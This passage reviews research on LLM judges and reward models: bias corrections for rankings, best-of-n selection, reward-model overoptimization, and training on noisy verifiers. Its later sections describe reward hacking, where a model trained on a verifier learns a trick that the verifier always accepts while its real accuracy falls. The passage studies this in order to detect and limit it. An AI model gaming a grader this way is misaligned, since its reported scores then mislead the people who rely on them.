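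Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by experiment. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, although the better ones came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

The twofold limit on the saving in human labels applies when judging an answer is about as hard as giving one. A reference answer makes judging easier. The best judge in Ho and colleagues' study had a reference, and its average correlation of 0.85 with the human labels would allow up to a 3.6-fold saving. But a reference also makes checking quicker for people, so each label avoided saves less time.

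Some methods use no human labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect labellers and infers their error rates from how they agree and disagree. It assumes that their errors are independent given the true label and observed features such as difficulty. This is a strong assumption for LLM judges, which share many of their errors. The paper recommends methods with human labels when a developer can get them and independence is doubtful.

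### Removing known biases from a ranking

Many leaderboards rank models by pairwise comparisons instead of accuracy. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each model a strength s and estimates the strengths from the wins and losses. To correct for a judge's biases, researchers add terms for them:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + c\,(x_A - x_B) + k\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

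Here x is a feature such as length, c is the judge's preference for that feature, and k is the judge's preference for the answer shown first.

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, fitted a statistical model of this type to GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench. They estimated that GPT-4 favoured models from its own family by 0.411 in log-odds, which would raise the chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50% to 60%. Being one standard deviation longer than the other answer added 0.163, which would raise that chance from 50% to 54%. The corrected and ordinary rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so they ordered about one pair of models in ten differently.

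It is doubtful that the corrected ranking is better than the original. Katoch and colleagues report that the correction raised models from the judge's provider the most, but removing a bias in their favour should have lowered them. The paper gives no margin of error for the family bonus and doesn't compare the corrected ranking with the human votes that MT-Bench also contains.

The family bonus is also hard to estimate for a deeper reason. Comparisons alone can't separate a judge's preference for a fixed feature from quality, as Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* Suppose long answers win more often than short ones, by an amount that corresponds to 1 unit of strength. The long answers may be 1 unit better and the judge fair, or the answers may be equally good and the judge biased by 1 unit. Any split in between predicts the same verdicts. More data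 doesn't help, and when Xu and colleagues increased the number of comparisons 26-fold, they still learned nothing about the split. A model's family is also fixed, so if all the verdicts come from GPT-4, the family bonus can't be separated from quality either. The preference for the first answer doesn't have this problem, because the same two answers can appear in both orders.

Software for such models still returns an estimate, because it has to assume something about the unknowns. The usual assumption is, in effect, that quality is unrelated to length, so any advantage of long answers must be bias. To test the consequences, Xu and colleagues measured how many of the truly best outputs a ranking placed at the top, with and without the correction.

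| Outputs | Judge | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed answers | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Constructed answers | GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Constructed answers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SummEval summaries | | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar chatbot answers | | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The assumption held for the constructed answers because the researchers built them from true and false statements and added empty elaboration to half of them at random. In SummEval, longer summaries tend to have higher human ratings, so the correction removed some real differences in quality. The Nectar result is less certain because its "true" ranking comes from GPT-4, which may itself favour longer answers.

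One remedy is to test the correction on a few pairs with trusted labels, and to use it only if the corrected ranking agrees with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected one does. Across 60 sets of outputs, this test never approved a harmful correction when it had ten or more labelled pairs. It was also conservative, approving the correction in only 59% of the sets where length was irrelevant to quality, even with 40 labelled pairs.

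A second remedy is to write the same content in a short and a long version and have the judge compare them. The two versions are equal in quality, so any preference for the long one is bias. Researchers can measure c this way without human labels, but only for the kind of padding they added. Real long answers may contain useful detail, which a judge may treat differently from padding.

With enough human preferences, a developer can instead correct the judge's confidence directly. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts this confidence to match how often people prefer an answer within each of many groups, such as pairs in which one answer is longer or comes from the judge's own model family. If people prefer the longer answer in 55% of pairs but the judge's average confidence in it is 70%, the method lowers the confidence. It can also reduce biases that nobody has named, but only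 if the pattern of errors shows up in the numerical representation of the answers that the method uses.

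## Choosing the best of many outputs, and training on the score

A developer can use some human labels to correct a model's average score for a judge's errors. This correction doesn't help when the score determines which single output a user gets. In *best-of-n selection*, a model writes n outputs for one prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Training on scores changes the model so that it writes more outputs that score well.

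### How much selection gains

Suppose that score and quality are jointly normal among the outputs for one prompt, with correlation r. If both are measured in standard deviations from the prompt's average, an output with score s has an expected quality of r × s. The kept output has the highest of n scores, so

$$E[\text{quality of the kept output}] = r \times E_n$$

where $E_n$ is the average highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.51 for n = 100.

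| Correlation within the prompt | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.82 | +1.41 | +2.01 |
| 0.2 | +0.21 | +0.35 | +0.50 |
| −0.6 | −0.62 | −1.06 | −1.50 |

An output at +1.41 is better than about 92% of the model's outputs for that prompt, and one at −1.06 is better than only 14%. With an inverted evaluator, a larger n makes the result worse. Selecting with a perfect evaluator would gain $E_n$, so r is also the share of the possible gain achieved.

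The r in this formula has to be calculated over outputs for the same prompt, so a correlation pooled across prompts can't be used. For example, Tian and colleagues calculated their correlation of −0.635 for CE-DeBERTa over answers to 200 different questions.

### Five judges choosing among four answers

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured both kinds of correlation on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 rated every answer from 0 to 100. The correlation between GPT-5's ratings and the reference scores was 0.47 when all answers were pooled, and 0.27 when each prompt's average was subtracted from both sets of scores. Choosing the answer that GPT-5 rated highest achieved 21% of the possible gain over a random choice.

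Five other judges rated the answers to a sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The normal formula predicts that the last two columns match, and they do to within six points. This is a little surprising, because the scores are far from normally distributed. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values and gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores 67% of the time.

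In a smaller test, GPT-4.1-mini chose among four answers from a single model, which is how developers usually apply best-of-n. The correlation within prompts was 0.29, but it captured only 2% of the gain. The test had only 24 prompts, so if results vary as much from prompt to prompt as in the main experiment, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points, and the 2% is no evidence against the formula.

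It is less clear what the reference scores measure. Landesberg took them as given from an earlier dataset. GPT-5.2's correlation of 0.87 with them seems too high if they are human opinions of open-ended answers, so they may come from a model related to GPT-5.2. If so, the ranking of the judges may not hold, but the comparison between pooled and within-prompt correlations still does.

The choice of test answers can also make a judge look better than it is. Adding one deliberately bad answer per prompt raised GPT-5's pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its share of the gain from 21% to 67%, although it was no better at telling the four ordinary answers apart.

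Having the judge compare two answers directly can avoid ties. On 7,000 pairs, this cut GPT-5's ties from 60% to 4% and raised its share of the possible gain from 21% to 61%. But when GPT-4.1-mini compared every pair among four answers, its share fell from 26% with single ratings to 12%. GPT-5's share also fell in a small version of this test, so direct comparison doesn't reliably help.

### What benchmark scores predict

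Developers often select outputs with a *reward model*, a network trained on preferences between pairs of outputs to score each output. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a benchmark can show which reward models will work well. Most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model must score the good one highest. The researchers then had 113 reward models choose among 16 outputs from one language model, on seven tests of mathematics, factual knowledge, programming and other skills.

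Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores and best-of-16 results had a correlation of 0.87. This is strong evidence that the benchmark can separate good reward models from poor ones. It is weaker evidence that the benchmark can help choose between two of the best, because the models varied widely in quality.

Benchmark scores predicted training results much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results, roughly equal to the 60.3 achieved by a standard method that uses no separate reward model. However, the researchers reported only the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, so any later decline in quality would not appear.

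Some reward models with top benchmark scores hardly improved the language model. They were built on a different base model from the one being trained, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the method behind a good reward model to one's own base model, instead of downloading the finished reward model. An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training.

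Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested LLM judges in the same role. In their benchmark, JETTS, ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters each choose among ten answers from one model. One of these answers is the model's default, which it writes by always taking the most probable next token. On the benchmark's scale, 0 means no better than the default answer and 1 means a perfect choice.

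The best judge scored 0.177. Random choice scored −0.193 because randomly sampled answers are worse on average than the default. Measured from random choice instead of the default, the best judge achieves about 31% of the possible gain, which is in the range that Landesberg found. Four of the ten judges did better than random choice but worse than the default. Judges helped most with following instructions, helped less with mathematics, and mostly made results worse on program code. On two mathematics datasets, no judge reliably beat taking the most common final answer.

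The answers used to test a judge should come from a single model. Zhou and colleagues point out that the original RewardBench pairs answers from different models, so a judge can often find the better one by its style. On that benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version of one judge was only 4 points behind the 70-billion-parameter version, but in JETTS the smaller version scored 0.039 and the larger one 0.177.

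### When more selection makes outputs worse

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) showed that a larger n does not always help with real reward models, although the formula implies that it does for any positive r. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model as the "gold" standard. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs with it and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then selected outputs by a small model's score and scored the selected outputs with the gold model. As selection became stronger, the gold score first rose and then fell.

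They measured the strength of selection by the distance d between the original and the selected outputs. For best-of-n,

$$d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}, \qquad \text{gold score} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The gold score is relative to the average output, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if the best n is 16, the gain disappears at about n = 4,200. The researchers fitted the formula on values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning has a slightly different form, but it also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher peaks.

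Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Random noise can't explain the fall. If the score were quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selection would partly favor outputs whose scores were high by luck, but expected quality would still rise with the score.

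A few overrated outputs can ruin selection. Suppose an evaluator's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with quality on 99% of outputs. The other 1% are one standard deviation worse than average but always get the top score. Choosing the highest-scoring output then selects one of these bad outputs whenever the candidates include one.

| Outputs per prompt | Expected quality without the flaw | With the flaw |
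|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.82 | +0.75 |
| 16 | +1.41 | +1.05 |
| 100 | +2.01 | +0.10 |
| 1,000 | +2.59 | −1.00 |

If 1% of outputs are flawed, at least one flawed output appears among 16 for 15% of prompts, and among 1,000 for practically all prompts. Even if the flawed outputs scored four standard deviations above average, the overall correlation would still be about 0.7. A validation sample of 200 random outputs would contain about two flawed ones. A developer who plans to choose from many outputs should therefore have people rate the selected outputs as well as random ones.

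*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied how the peak depends on the amount of training data. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and smaller reward models were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each reward model then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Using 500 times as many comparisons, 300,000 instead of 600, raises that square root by only 40%.

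The same curve fitted nearly as well when random noise had changed a third of the labels. This suggests random labelling errors are a fairly minor problem with enough data. But neither study tested the errors that people and reward models may share, because both treated the gold model's score as the truth.

### Training on noisy verdicts

In newer work, researchers train models on verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect". The model writes several answers to a prompt, a *verifier* (such as a set of software tests or an LLM judge) marks them, and training makes the ones marked correct more probable. These experiments are mostly on programming and reasoning, where researchers can check whether an answer is actually correct.

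The effect of the verifier's errors depends partly on its Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). *Rate or Fate?* (2026) found that errors mainly slow training when J is positive, but that the model gets steadily worse when J is negative.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added random errors to the marks while training Qwen3 8B to write short programs. With error rates up to 20%, the trained model scored within 1 percentage point of one trained on clean marks, and at 30% within about 2 points, though the confidence intervals allow larger losses. These small losses make sense because J is still 0.4 when 30% of passes and 30% of fails are flipped.

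LLM judges' errors, however, are systematic rather than random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that such errors in a verifier could delay training, make it plateau at a lower level or make it collapse. The verifier's initial error rate did not fully explain which of these happened. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly concluded from 58 studies that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate, and that the most dangerous error is accepting wrong answers that the model can learn to produce.

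This is compatible with the result about J, which treats correct and wrong answers as two groups. Even when J is high, one kind of wrong answer can do better than correct ones. Suppose 50% of a model's answers are correct, 1% use a trick that the verifier always accepts, and 49% contain other errors. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers and 4% of those with other errors. Its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.94, which would look excellent in a validation study. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, training with strength b multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by exp(b × acceptance rate), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

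| Training strength b | Correct answers | Answers the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 48% |
| 5 | 96% | 89% |
| 20 | 87% | 91% |
| 40 | 48% | 95% |
| 60 | 11% | 99% |

Training first removes ordinary errors, and accuracy nearly doubles. After that, the main thing left to learn is that the trick scores slightly higher than correct answers. Someone who saw only the last column would think the model was still improving.

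In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out when accepted answers increase while correct ones decrease. They also showed that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. They proposed auditing some of the answers for correctness and using the results to correct the training signal. In their experiments, which included a language model, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

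An LLM judge that scores summaries could create the same problem. GPT-4 gave SummEval summaries with predictable wording higher marks than people did, so a model trained on such marks could learn to write more and more predictable text. Having people rate a few dozen new summaries at regular intervals during training would show whether quality was still rising with the score.

### Rewriting summaries with a judge's ratings

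An imperfect judge can also be useful. Besides comparing metrics, Nguyen and colleagues built a loop called LLM-ReSum, in which an LLM's ratings guide the rewriting of summaries:

1. A model summarises the document.
2. An LLM judge rates the summary from 1 to 5 on clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and explains each rating in a sentence or two.
3. If every rating is at least 4, the loop stops. Otherwise a model rewrites the summary, using the ratings, the explanations and the source document.
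4. The judge rates the new version, and the loop allows up to three rewrites. If none of them reaches 4 on every criterion, the program keeps the version whose lowest rating is highest.

Graduate students compared first-draft summaries of news articles, scientific papers and patents with rewritten versions, without knowing which was which. They preferred the rewritten version overall in 89% of cases, for coverage in 97%, for accuracy in 62% and for clarity in only 46%. Their agreement was good (alpha of 0.78), although the paper gives the number of raters as 3 in one place and 29 in another.

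It is unclear how the summaries for this comparison were chosen. The judge gave most first drafts more than 4, so the loop rarely rewrote anything. The accuracy rating rose from 3.20 to 4.25 among weak CNN summaries but only from 4.49 to 4.51 over all CNN summaries, so the loop rewrote about 2% of them if the others stayed the same. The paper describes a random sample of 90 documents, but such a sample would contain only a few rewritten summaries, and people could hardly have preferred the new version in 89% of cases. Perhaps the researchers had every summary rewritten for this test. The 89% therefore shows that people liked the rewritten versions, but not that the loop noticeably improves an average summary.

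The increase from 3.20 to 4.25 is weaker evidence than the human preferences, because the ratings seem to come from the same judge that guides the rewriting. The rewriting continues until the ratings reach 4 or the attempts run out.

Zhou and colleagues tested a similar loop and got worse results. A judge criticised an answer and the model revised it, up to nine times. No judge's feedback led to better results than both the default answer and one chosen from ten separate answers. Averaged over all tasks, results were 0.4% to 6% below the better of the two. The critiques often concerned style and missed real mistakes, and some led the model to change a correct answer into a wrong one.

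The task probably explains much of the difference. A model can check a comment such as "The summary leaves out the second claim of the patent" against the source and act on it. Correcting a mathematical proof or a program requires finding the error, and a judge that couldn't solve the problem itself may miss it. Human preferences fit this explanation, since the rewritten summaries gained most in coverage, which a model can improve just by adding facts from the source.

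The loop also limits the damage a bad judge can do. It compares at most four versions, far too few to find the rare bad outputs that a judge overrates in large-scale selection. It leaves most summaries unchanged. If the judge is too lenient, the loop keeps a weak first draft, which would have been used without the loop. A judge that is too strict does more harm, because the loop can then replace a good summary with a worse one.

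But the two studies also made different comparisons. Zhou and colleagues tested the revised answer against one chosen from ten separate answers, while Nguyen and colleagues compared the rewritten summary only with the first draft. The rewritten summaries may simply have been longer, which would raise coverage and could lower clarity. To find out how much the judge contributed, researchers could compare the loop's summaries with two alternatives of about the same length, a rewrite that followed a plain instruction to add missing points and the draft that the same judge rated best out of four fresh ones.
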